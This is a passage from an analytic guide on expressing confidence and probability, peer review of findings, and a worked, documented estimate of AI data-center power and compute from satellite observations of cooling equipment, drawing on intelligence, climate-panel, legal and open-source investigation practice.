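One reason is that ODNI never defined the levels. The 2007 version of its directive required analysts to state their confidence and explain the basis for it, but did not define the term. In the current version, ODNI writes that confidence "may be based on" the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI still doesn't explain what separates moderate confidence from high.

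Agencies filled the gap differently. According to the National Intelligence University, most used three confidence levels, and all gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Two agencies with the same file on Stony Creek could therefore grade it "high" and "moderate" without either making a mistake.

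Earlier analysts had used the word "confidence" in other ways. In a 1953 paper on Soviet production statistics, it referred to the reliability of individual figures. In 1984 an intelligence committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that actually matched expressions of likelihood with ranges of probability. The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons contained confidence levels that nobody had explained. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether the agencies expressed uncertainty properly.

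The university also noticed that most products appeared to default to "moderate". It didn't establish why, but a cautious analyst has an obvious reason to choose a grade that is hard to criticize whatever happens. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* recounts that some scholars believe national security organizations discourage analytic risks. Whatever the cause, a grade that most judgments share is of little use to a reader, as with the many B2s in the Army's trial of the Admiralty code.

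A more basic objection is that the same factors affect both scales. Better sources both raise an analyst's confidence and justify a probability further from 50%. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst predicting that one imaginary country, Sylvania, will invade another, Freedonia, tomorrow. The analyst can sensibly call the invasion probable with moderate confidence, but the university considers it nonsensical to call it almost certain with low confidence.

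That is usually right, but not always. An investigator who knows nothing about a particular large building can still say that it is almost certainly not an AI data center, because very few large buildings are. ODNI's wording allows the investigator to report either low confidence, because nobody has looked at this building, or high confidence, because the figure for large buildings in general is reliable.

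The university set out four options and asked its readers to choose:

- reinforce the levels by defining them clearly and testing the new guidance widely, with a real possibility of abandoning it;
- refine the concept itself, so that it is clear how the evidence leads to the grade;
- replace the levels with another way of expressing uncertainty;
- do nothing.

It suggested that the concept itself was at fault, in which case better guidance would not help much. Since then, ODNI has made only technical amendments to its directive. One made the official who hears complaints about biased analysis more independent, and a later one required annual training for analysts. ODNI still does not define the confidence levels, so it has in effect chosen not to address the problem in the directive.

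### The climate panel's grid

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to rate evidence and agreement separately before they state their confidence in a finding. Under guidance it issued in 2010, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement, meaning how far the studies and experts reach the same conclusion, as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence should rise as evidence and agreement improve, but the panel does not assign a fixed level to each of the nine combinations of ratings.

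The panel used a simpler scheme for its 2007 report, defining "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. This made confidence a second scale of likelihood. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, reviewed the panel's work and found that authors had given high confidence to some statements with little evidence. The panel now tells authors not to treat confidence as a probability. If they give a probability without a confidence level, readers may assume that confidence is high or very high.

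The grid's main benefit is that it shows readers both ratings. "Limited evidence, high agreement" means there are few sources and they agree, which a reader could not learn from "medium confidence". But circular reporting produces the same pattern, so an investigator who borrows the grid should rate agreement between original sources, not between reports.

Agreement also means less when few people have studied the question. Climate scientists can often compare dozens of papers, but only one team may have investigated a given data center. Any agreement is then between that team's own methods, such as estimates from cooling equipment and from the power supply, and the team should say so.

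### Saying what would change the number

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue that people use "confidence" for three separate ideas: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion about the probability, and how far the probability might move with new information. A single grade can't express all three. At Stony Creek, the evidence is reliable and another image would hardly change the estimated probability, which suggests high confidence. But the evidence conflicts, so reasonable people might still put the chance anywhere from 30% to 70%.

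An investigator can express confidence in a sentence or two. For Elm Fork, the report could read: "We think there is a 50% chance that the site is running. A thermal image, which we could buy within a week, would move this to about 90% or about 10%." An official who reads this can decide whether to wait a week for the image.

Readers can also check the arithmetic. The possible future figures, weighted by how probable each one is, have to average out to the present figure. For Elm Fork, each result of the image is equally probable:

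(0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 50%

Readers can test a percentage in ways that they cannot test a grade of "moderate". If an investigator says 70% today and expects the next image either to raise the figure to 90% or to leave it unchanged, the figure should already be above 70%. Once the image arrives, anyone can also see whether the estimate moved as far as the investigator predicted.

Friedman and Zeckhauser ran two experiments. In the first, each of the three ideas had a distinct effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In the second, people with no experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts. This suggests that the distinctions are not too subtle to use, but neither experiment showed that using them led to better outcomes.

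The method also requires the investigator to name the new information in advance. An investigator can easily name a thermal image, but would find it hard to anticipate a former employee coming forward with photographs of the server rooms. The predicted movement therefore covers only the information the investigator has thought of.

### Standards of proof

Lawyers choose a threshold and say whether a finding has met it. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center note that international courts usually require proof "beyond reasonable doubt", while commissions of inquiry have most often used the lower standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". At the International Criminal Court, judges need reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime to issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. In civil cases,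 many national courts ask only whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. This is the only one of these standards with an obvious numerical equivalent, just over 50%.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, which reported in 2018, took "reasonable grounds" to require enough reliable first-hand information, consistent with other information, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably conclude that an incident had happened. This standard combines likelihood and the quality of the evidence, which American agencies try to keep separate.

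A lower threshold suits an inquiry because inquiries can't send anyone to prison, usually can't compel witnesses or search buildings, and often produce findings that lead to further investigation. Announcing one threshold in advance also makes it harder for an inquiry's members to demand stronger proof of claims they would prefer not to make.

But the threshold is only a minimum. An inquiry may consider one finding barely credible enough to publish and another almost certain, yet say of both that there are "reasonable grounds" to believe them. A government that wants to dismiss the stronger finding can then point out, correctly, that reasonable grounds would not be enough to convict anyone.

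### Why Bellingcat and GLAN refuse to grade

In their procedures for Ukraine, Bellingcat and GLAN rule out "formal confidence gradings or degrees of likelihood" for any finding. They recommend phrases such as "appears to be", "suggests", "indicates" and "strongly indicates". They also warn investigators not to hedge facts they can establish. If someone posted a video on March 12, for example, the investigator should write that the event must have taken place on or before that date.

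Bellingcat and GLAN do not explain the ban, but their legal briefing suggests some reasons for it. In England and Wales, the jury decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence after hearing all the evidence, and at the International Criminal Court the judges do. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center add that weight depends partly on what other evidence supports or contradicts the fact in question. An investigator who has seen only online material can't know what the witnesses will say. If the investigator writes "80%" and the judges then watch the videos behind that figure, they might count the same evidence twice.

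The briefing also reminds investigators that they are not giving expert opinion at this stage, so they do not have to reach a view on anything. An expert witness can do that later, under questioning.

A number could also help the defense. An investigator who writes "80%" has conceded a one in five chance of being wrong, and a lawyer would probably call that reasonable doubt. Changing a grade could be awkward too, because the investigators write in Google Docs, which keeps earlier drafts, and the defense may be entitled to see any change that helps its case. A lawyer who found that "moderate" had become "high" the day before publication would ask why.

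These are good reasons in a courtroom, where the judges can question the investigator and hear other evidence, but a reader outside court has only the text. "Strongly indicates" still expresses a degree of confidence, and Bellingcat and GLAN don't define it. Their team had ten investigators, who may not all have meant the same thing by "suggests" and "indicates". Nobody can measure the team's calibration, because there are no probabilities to compare with the results.

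The Berkeley Protocol sets no scale for confidence or likelihood, and its glossary defines neither word. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, which published it, ask investigators not to overstate their conclusions but let them choose the wording. Amnesty's report on the Mariupol theater used everyday language, calling an airstrike the most likely explanation. Readers could examine the reasons for that conclusion but had to guess how confident Amnesty was.

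### One finding in five styles

The table below shows five styles of stating the finding that the building at Larkfield is a data center. The evidence is the same satellite image and permit application as before. Suppose the investigator puts the probability at 90%.

| Style | The finding | What a hostile reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| American agencies | "Larkfield is very likely (80–95%) a data center. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because most of the evidence comes from one satellite image." | Whether the evidence really depends on one image and, given enough past findings, whether "very likely" claims prove true 80–95% of the time. The reader can't check "moderate" without a definition. |
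| Climate panel | "Larkfield is a data center (medium evidence, high agreement, high confidence)." | Whether the image and the permit application are independent. The reader can't check how the two ratings led to "high confidence". |
| Friedman and Zeckhauser | "We put the chance that Larkfield is a data center at 90%. Other analysts with this file might say 80% to 95%. A floor plan would move our figure to about 99% or about 5%." | The range, by giving the file to other analysts, and the predicted movement, by obtaining a floor plan. |
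| UN inquiry | "There are reasonable grounds to believe that Larkfield is a data center." | Whether the evidence meets the published standard. The reader can't tell whether the investigator's figure was 60% or 99%. |
| Bellingcat and GLAN | "The building appears to be a data center. The image shows 40 chillers, 24 generators and two loading docks. The application lists 30 generators." | Every count in the image and the application. The reader can't check how sure "appears to be" is. |

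The grades are the least useful part of the table for persuading a hostile reader. Larkfield's operator could argue about "moderate" or "high" indefinitely, because no agreed test would settle the matter. The operator would find it harder to dispute the number of chillers, or to explain why it won't release a floor plan that could prove the investigator wrong.

The best choice for an audit file is therefore to list the evidence as Bellingcat and GLAN do, then give a probability, state its main weakness in plain words, and say what information would change it. If an agency's rules require a confidence level, the analyst should print the definition next to it. An investigator who expects a criminal trial has good reason to leave out the probability, and should decide before writing the first draft, because deleting the figure later may not keep it from the defense.

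If the investigator names the decisive document, a dishonest operator will know what to forge, so the investigator should also specify where it has to come from. A floor plan that the county received before the dispute began would be much stronger evidence than one the operator produced afterward.

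## Having the work checked by colleagues and critics

An investigator who puts the chance that Larkfield is a data center at 90% may have miscounted the chillers or overlooked a simpler explanation. It is better for a colleague to find the mistake before publication than for the operator to find it afterward. The report also needs to record what the reviewers checked, because a reader can't tell from "two colleagues reviewed this report" whether they recounted the chillers or only proofread the text.

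### Who checks what

Six of the ten investigators on Bellingcat and GLAN's team for Ukraine did the first analysis, three reviewed it and one led the team. Lawyers set up the entries for each investigation in a shared database, and the investigators then reviewed and completed them. Bellingcat and GLAN do not say in their list of roles whether a reviewer repeats the work or only reads the report. But the database has fields for an open query and the person who should answer it, so a reviewer can record a doubt.

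Amnesty International gives much of its initial checking to student volunteers. According to Amnesty's *The Digital Verification Corps*, more than 100 students volunteer at any one time, and they warn researchers when a video is not what someone claimed. The document does not state how many students check each item, in what order, or who rechecks their work. "Verified" could therefore mean that one student looked at a video or that three did. The Berkeley Protocol recommends peer review in a footnote to its chapter on reporting, where investigators could easily miss it.

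American agencies have more formal arrangements. ODNI requires each agency to evaluate its own analysis against the common standards and to report on its evaluation program every year. It also reviews work from across the agencies, on topics it chooses annually, and prepares the findings for Congress. An analyst who thinks a report is biased or politicized must normally complain within the agency first. If that fails, or if the analyst doubts that the agency will keep the complaint confidential, the analyst can go to ODNI's ombuds, who can arbitrate or open an inquiry. The ombuds works confidentially, which protects the analyst, but readers of the report may never learn of the complaint. ODNI does want analysts to point out significant differences between agencies to readers.

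### Whether the reviewer sees the first answer

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other examiners confirmed the match, but they already knew the first examiner's conclusion. Spanish police later matched the print to an Algerian man.

Dror, Charlton and Péron used that case in an experiment reported in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had judged to be matches years earlier, and told them that these were the mistaken prints from the Mayfield case. Four of the five changed their answers. The sample was tiny, and the suggestion was unusually strong. A much larger study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011),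 had 169 examiners each compare about 100 pairs. Five examiners declared a false match. The researchers found that a second examiner working independently would have caught all the false matches and most of the missed matches.

Blind checking catches more mistakes but leaves more disagreements to resolve. Suppose an analyst sorts 100 buildings into data centers and other buildings, and gets 10 wrong. A second analyst, who is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, sorts the same buildings without seeing the first set of answers. The second analyst will contradict about nine of the 10 wrong answers, but also about nine of the 90 right ones, so the two will have about 18 disagreements to resolve. If the second analyst instead sees the first answers and accepts half of them without checking, they will catch only four or five of the mistakes.

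Assuming that reviewers make unrelated mistakes is optimistic. Two colleagues who learned to recognize chillers from the same guide may misidentify the same units, and blind checking will not reveal the error.

A blind reviewer can't judge an argument they haven't read, so they should repeat the important observations first, save the answers with a date, and only then read the report. For Larkfield, the reviewer would receive the satellite image and the question "How many chillers are there?" without the investigator's figure of 40. Repeating every search would roughly double the work, so the reviewer can repeat the steps that could change the finding most and read the rest. The review note should state which steps the reviewer repeated and which they only read.

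### Grading finished reports

ODNI has an internal scale for grading analysis, which does not appear to be public, but van Gelder describes how it works. Two raters score a report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on eight of the nine standards for analytic writing, such as the description of sources and the quality of the argument. They rate the ninth, on accurate judgments, using three levels without numbers. The raters then discuss their scores, agree on an evaluation and add written comments, and a third person checks the result.

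Van Gelder belonged to the SWARM Project, a research group that studied the scale. The group's *Better Together* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2019) found poor agreement between individual raters' scores, but combined scores from three people who had worked independently were reasonably consistent. ODNI's first two raters confer, so their scores may be either more or less consistent than those in the study.

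Averaging helps because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If r is the correlation between two raters' scores, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k raters is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r were 0.4, for example, the averages of two groups of three would have a correlation of about 0.67.

But raters can agree with one another and still miss what matters. Participants in the study thought the scale encouraged box-ticking, in which a tired rater rewards a report for having a passage on assumptions without checking whether it names the right ones. Adding up the scores would make this worse, because a report with hopeless logic and full marks for everything else would get 21 points out of 24. In another study, the group found that scores on the scale broadly matched its own members' assessments of quality, but nobody has an independent measure of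 quality to test either against.

Van Gelder suggests that reviewers could instead look for specific problems and mark a report down for each one. That would suit an audit file much better, because an outsider can check a criticism like "the report never explains why these units are chillers" but can do little with a score like "2 out of 3 for argument".

### Lawyers attack a video

Bellingcat and GLAN had critics test their method in the 2021 mock hearing. *Putting Principles into Practice*, by Minogue, Allen and colleagues, describes the hearing in detail, though three of the four authors worked for GLAN. The disputed evidence was a real video, 2 minutes and 20 seconds long, that Bellingcat had found on Twitter. It shows people in Sana'a, Yemen, trying to pull someone from the rubble after an airstrike on the presidential office on May 7, 2018, when a second strike hits. In the fictional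 case, a Saudi pilot charged in London with war crimes admitted to the attack but said he had carried it out at 7 a.m., when no civilians were there.

The defense lawyers wanted the judge to exclude the video. They raised several objections:

- Nobody knew who had filmed it, and the man who posted it was hostile to the Saudi-led coalition.
- It was an edited copy, and Twitter had removed the original metadata.
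- Search engines might have kept evidence in the pilot's favor from the investigators.
- The prosecution's expert was not independent, and anyone could learn his techniques without formal training.

Nick Waters, a Bellingcat analyst, played the expert under a fictional name but with his own qualifications. He conceded that no internet search is neutral and described the steps investigators take to reduce bias.

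Judge Joanna Korner, who now sits at the International Criminal Court, admitted the video. She relied on the expert's analysis, other posts about the attack, a doctor's account of the casualties and the pilot's admission. The video had also appeared online too soon after the attack for anyone to have made such a sophisticated fake. She excluded the words spoken in the video because they could prejudice a jury more than help it. She accepted Waters's character as an expert, although she found during the two-hour hearing that he met the criteria for expert evidence "with the exception of peer review".

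The prosecution had made this easier by claiming little. It used the video to show the time of day, the damage, the clear sky and the presence of civilians, but not to show that no soldiers were there, so it could freely admit that someone might have cut soldiers out.

The hearing also exposed a misunderstanding that a better record would have prevented. The expert said he had checked the file for manipulation. The lawyers thought he meant a forensic examination, but he had only confirmed that his copy was identical to the one online.

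The exercise had large gaps as a test. The organizers left out the chain of custody for lack of time, and they invented both the doctor and the pilot's admission. Minogue and colleagues acknowledge that a court would be unlikely to admit such a video without other evidence of the attack.

Bellingcat and GLAN revised their draft to address the issues raised at the hearing. For example, in discussing search engines they now prefer "algorithmic effects" to "algorithmic bias", because a tailored search can help a skilled investigator find obscure local posts. Minogue and colleagues recommend peer review in which a second person repeats a geolocation and reaches the same result. They warn that an analyst who has matched several landmarks may subconsciously ignore a small anomaly, especially in the countryside, where there are fewer distinctive features. Four outside lawyers and academics later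 reviewed the whole method but did not check individual investigations.

Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors trust* describes a later exercise, which the organizers filmed so researchers could study how mock jurors discuss this kind of evidence.

### Amnesty's statement on Ukrainian forces

On August 4, 2022, Amnesty published a press release accusing Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians by basing themselves in residential areas, schools and hospitals. Its researchers had documented at least 42 instances in 19 towns and villages. Amnesty concluded that Ukraine had violated the laws of war.

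President Volodymyr Zelensky criticized the statement sharply, and the head of Amnesty's Ukrainian office resigned. The Atlantic Council's *Amnesty announces review as Ukraine report backlash continues* presents the critics' case that Amnesty had fed Russian propaganda and so endangered the civilians it meant to protect. Amnesty's defenders could point out that it had published more than two dozen pieces on Russian violations since February. Human Rights Watch and the UN's human rights office had also released similar findings about Ukrainian forces without such a reaction.

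Amnesty asked five specialists in the laws of war to review its press release. In *Report of the Legal Review Panel on the Amnesty International Press Release*, Gillard, Heller and colleagues (2023) held that the victim of an invasion is open to criticism, because the same rules bind both sides. They found the central factual claim, that troops had based themselves close to civilians, reasonably substantiated, but judged the legal conclusion too categorical.

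The law requires a defending army to keep its forces away from civilians only "to the maximum extent feasible". Amnesty's researchers believed that the troops could have gone elsewhere, but they had no information from the Ukrainian military about why it had chosen those places. An artillery unit may need a particular angle of fire, for example, and soldiers may need a building with water and electricity. The researchers told the panel that they had considered some of these reasons. Gillard and colleagues found no mention of them in the press release or any other written analysis, so nobody else could check that part of the reasoning. The panel concluded that Amnesty could have written that Ukraine "could or might" have broken the law.

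The panel also doubted the claim that Ukrainian forces "routinely" used schools. The researchers had found signs of military use at 22 of the 29 schools they visited, but they had presumably gone to places that Russia had attacked. Those 29 schools are therefore weak evidence about the thousands of others in the region.

The panel could not verify the evidence independently. An Amnesty representative sat in on the interviews but did not restrict the questions. Amnesty also commented on a draft, though the panel decided which comments to accept. The panel finished its review in February 2023, but Articles of War's *The Expert Panel’s Review of Amnesty International’s Allegations of Ukrainian IHL Violations* (2023) quotes a *New York Times* report from that April that Amnesty "sat for months" on it.

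According to the panel, some of Amnesty's own staff had expressed largely the same reservations before publication, including in the last stages of the internal review. Amnesty International's *Ukraine Organizational Report* (2023), which its international board published, describes another example. One sentence in the draft implied that satellite images confirmed the presence of troops near civilians, when the images showed only destruction around the sites. The Evidence Lab asked for its removal, but the sentence stayed in. The head of the Ukrainian office also pressed Amnesty to give the government a chance to respond. Managers agreed on July 15 but did not send a letter until July 27, which left the defense ministry five working days to reply.

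The objections had little effect partly because no one could see them all together. Amnesty's rules called for three stages of review, but the legal review began while colleagues were still commenting on the draft. Several reviewers, including the secretary general, read it without knowing what earlier reviewers had disputed. People raised concerns in separate emails and calls, and in practice the rules let a manager decide whether to tell the other reviewers about a disagreement. The staff did underestimate the strength of the public reaction, having assumed that readers would know about Amnesty's earlier work on Russian attacks.

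The board recommended that Amnesty keep a log explaining how it had dealt with each concern, and that both later approvers and the people who had raised the concerns be able to read it. It also wanted both sides of any substantial disagreement to check that a written summary reflected their position. Staff would have a way to object outside the chain of management, and Amnesty could call in outside experts. With such a log, whoever gave the final approval would have had to read the Evidence Lab's objection and either correct the sentence or explain why it should stay.

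### A specimen review note

The fictional note below applies these recommendations to Larkfield. The investigator's power estimate depends on a count of 40 chillers, and the reviewer is not sure the count is right.

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding under review | Larkfield's IT power is 50 to 75 megawatts, judging by its cooling equipment. Draft of June 9, 2026. |
| People | Investigator: R. Okafor. Reviewer: L. Brandt, who had no earlier part in the work. |
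| Work done before seeing the draft | Brandt counted the cooling units in the image of March 3 (item 2) and saved the result on June 10 at 09:40: 34 chillers and 6 units of uncertain type. |
| Work done afterward | Brandt read the draft and repeated the power calculation, but did not repeat the permit search. |
| Agreed | The building is a data center. The image shows 24 generators. The arithmetic is correct. |
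| Disputed | Whether six units along the north edge are chillers. |
| Okafor's view | They are. Their length and width match the manufacturer's photographs (item 10). |
| Brandt's view | They may be air handlers, which circulate air inside the building. No fans are visible, although a shadow covers part of each unit. |
| Effect on the finding | With 34 chillers, the estimate falls to between 43 and 64 megawatts. Both ranges include the operator's figure of 60. |
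| What would settle it | A sharp image from around midday, when the shadow is shorter. Okafor ordered one on June 11. |
| Status | Unresolved. Okafor and Brandt have both read this note and accept its account of their views. |
| Decision | M. Ferreira, the editor, read this note and approved publication on June 12, with both estimates in the text. |
| Published wording | "We estimate 50 to 75 megawatts if all 40 units are chillers. Our reviewer could confirm only 34, which would give 43 to 64 megawatts." |

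## A worked record of a data-center compute estimate

The power estimate for the fictional Larkfield site is proportional to the number of chillers, so if six of the 40 units counted are not chillers, the estimate falls by 15%. An estimate of computing capacity has more steps, and an error in any of them changes the final number proportionally. Epoch AI, whose database now covers 96 data centers, has published its formulas, so an outsider can write out the steps, test some of them and see which inputs depend on someone's word.

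### From cooling units to H100-equivalents

In the table below, an observed input is one that anyone can measure in an image. A reported input comes from a company, a government or a data sheet, and an assumed input is Epoch AI's own choice.

| Step | Formula | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cooling units | A count | Observed: the number of units, their floor area, and the number and diameter of their fans. Assumed: the type of unit, if the image leaves any doubt. |
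| 2. Cooling capacity | Capacity per unit × number of units | Reported: specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which Epoch AI used to fit its model. Assumed: the owner runs the units in a typical way. |
| 3. IT power | Cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead | Assumed: the overhead. |
| 4. Number of chips | IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead) | Reported: chip power. Assumed: the overheads and, unless a company has disclosed it, the type of chip. |
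| 5. H100-equivalents | Number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) | Reported: the peak, from data sheets. |

Step 3 allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives only a range for this cooling overhead, between 1 and the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. The default peak PUE is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. With a peak PUE of 1.4, IT power could be anywhere from 71% to 100% of the cooling capacity, so an opponent would need the exact overhead to repeat the calculation.

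Step 4 has two overheads. The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking equipment in the same servers as the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers other computing equipment in the building. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates the server overhead from data sheets and sets the IT overhead at 1.14. For other chips, it uses a combined figure of 1.74, taken from the specifications of an Nvidia server, the GB200 NVL72. If a company has disclosed how many chips it uses, Epoch AI can run this step backward, from chips to IT power. It trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often.

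The constant in step 5 is the H100's peak throughput without sparsity, a shortcut that most work can't use. Nvidia's data sheet gives the peak with sparsity, which is twice as high. Halving the data-sheet figure for one chip but not the other will cause a factor-of-two error.

After step 2, the only observation that still matters is the date a building started operating, which helps Epoch AI guess which chips are inside.

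### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

Step 2 is the easiest to test. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document puts the nominal water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one cooling-tower ton, and one ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

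144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by only 0.6%, which is impressive for a model that uses little more than the size and number of the fans. The permit gives a flow of water, though, and the convention converts that to heat by assuming the towers cool the water by 10°F. If Google's towers cool it by 12°F, the same flow removes 254 megawatts. Epoch AI accepts that the real capacity could be half or double its model's prediction, depending on how the owner runs the equipment, although it hasn't seen an error that large. It has compared the model with a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly perfect in both.

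With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, a building with 210.5 megawatts of cooling should have 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's database page for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists 79 megawatts for each building, which would require an overhead of about 2.7. Google may have installed spare towers or planned for denser chips, or Epoch AI may have had better evidence than the cooling, but the page doesn't explain the difference.

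A rival's specialists would notice this gap quickly. If Google has more than twice the cooling its computers need, Huawei could too, in which case an estimate based on cooling alone would be much too high.

### Six figures for Abilene

Epoch AI has more evidence about Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas. Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI found six sources for total facility power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147 megawatts as "the most trustworthy and consistent estimate".

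The *Methodology* doesn't list the six. The diagram below sorts the evidence Epoch AI has mentioned publicly, which may not match the six exactly. Question marks show suspected links.

```
Crusoe's design
├── 1.2 gigawatts for eight buildings: 150 megawatts each
├── 103 megawatts of IT power per building:
│   about 144 megawatts in total, with a peak PUE of 1.4
├── 50,000 chips per building
│   └── Epoch AI's estimate from the chips
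├─?─ Air-permit application for Buildings 1 and 2
├─?─ Two substations, 1.2 gigawatts in all: 150 megawatts each
└─?─ Oracle, September 2026: 618 megawatts of IT power
     for six buildings

Satellite images
└── Epoch AI's estimate from the chillers
```

Only the chiller estimate is clearly independent of what Crusoe has said. Most of the rest could come from one set of plans, in which case their agreement shows mainly that Crusoe is consistent.

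insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) gives more than 200 megawatts for the first two buildings and up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" for each building. Taken literally, that would be 3.6 million chips per building, because an NVL72 is a server with 72 chips. If the writer meant GB200s, which contain two chips each, it would be 100,000. Epoch AI reads such phrases as counting single chips, which gives 50,000. The power figure supports that reading, since 100,000 chips would need about twice as much power. But an analyst who used the power figure to interpret the chip count can't then use the chip count as an independent check on the power figure.

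The same announcement's figure of "more than 200 megawatts" for two buildings fits their IT power, while the 1.2 gigawatts in Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* fits the whole campus's total power, including cooling. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) warns that companies have not consistently reported one or the other for the Stargate sites.

Oracle gave its figure later, on September 10, 2026, when an executive told investors that the customer had six buildings, with 618 megawatts in total. That is exactly six times 103, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes. Oracle owns the chips and has its own means of knowing, so its statement is better evidence than a newspaper's repetition of Crusoe's. Still, the exact match suggests that both companies were quoting the same design specification.

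The *Methodology* doesn't say which source gave 190 megawatts, 29% above the chosen figure, or why Epoch AI trusted it less. If the source was the cooling model, Epoch AI trusted the builder's figure over its own method. That would matter for Horinger, where the power estimate depends mainly on the cooling model. Three sentences would have been enough to name the sources, say which ones share an origin, and explain the choice.

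Epoch AI has also changed its figures since. Its database guide gives 288 megawatts for the first two buildings, or 144 each instead of 147. An earlier version of its page on the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), gave 421 megawatts of IT power for four buildings. The current version gives 412, probably because of Oracle's statement, since 412 is four times 103. Both changes are about 2% and hardly affect the result, but a log of revisions would have kept a critic from using them against the estimate.

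Another revision was much larger. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that four buildings at Abilene were in operation. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which is enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that the third and fourth buildings started around May 23, and it explains its reasoning well on its page for the site. Its April figure for operating capacity was probably twice the true one because buildings that looked finished from above were not yet fully operating.

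### The wrong cooling type at Fairwater

Crusoe's report confirms that Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, as Epoch AI had concluded from the images. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook the cooling equipment for evaporative cooling towers. Its model for towers gave 1.5 gigawatts, which Epoch AI recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the first estimate.

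Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts for four buildings, or around a gigawatt each, and warned that its estimates for this site were "somewhat more speculative" than the others. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the current figure for the first building is about 440 megawatts of total facility power, so the published projection was roughly double. The warning was right, but readers couldn't have known from its wording that the error might be that large.

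Epoch AI caught the 1.5-gigawatt error because the number was absurd. It would probably have missed a mistake that made a building look 50% too powerful. Slightly widening the range also doesn't cover a mistake about the cooling type, because the true figure is near one of two values and unlikely to be between them. If the type is in doubt, the record should give the result for each type and the chance that each is correct, as with the warehouse possibility at Elm Fork.

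### How accurate the power estimates are

Where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, its cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI expects any given estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts.

There are two reasons to treat these figures as optimistic for a new site. Epoch AI says in a note that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model on the reference data. A model usually does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, such as IT power calculated from a number of chips. The best test would be to publish estimates for ten new sites, wait for the companies or regulators to disclose the true figures, and score the estimates without changing the model.

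### The calculation for Horinger

Estimating the compute at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia takes two more steps than the general method, because some racks may be empty and one finished building may not be running. The figures below are from November 2026 and come from Cottier and Bye's article and the site record, in which Epoch AI dates each building's progress.

| Step | Result | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
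| Cooling units on four buildings | A count for each building | Observed: satellite images, most recently from August 2026. |
| IT power that the cooling could support | 286 MW | Assumed: the cooling model and overhead suit this site. |
| Share of the racks in use | About 216 MW | Reported: about 76% occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area. |
| Buildings in operation | 170 MW in three buildings | Observed: finished buildings and moving fans. Assumed: each is as full as the area's average. |
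| Chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Assumed: the types follow Huawei's estimated sales four months earlier. |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | Reported: Huawei's disclosures, which imply 0.76 H100e for each 910C. |

Satellite images provide evidence that the buildings are running. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves colored "ghosts" in the image. Cottier and Bye found these ghosts on several cooling towers. They also saw what looked like water vapor above at least one tower. These signs show that the cooling is on, but not whether the racks are half full or completely full, since the fans turn in both cases.

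Cottier and Bye describe the buildings in each zone as nearly identical, yet the site record adds 45 megawatts when the first South building starts and 83 megawatts when the second does. The difference isn't explained on the page, but a critic can look for the cause in the published spreadsheet.

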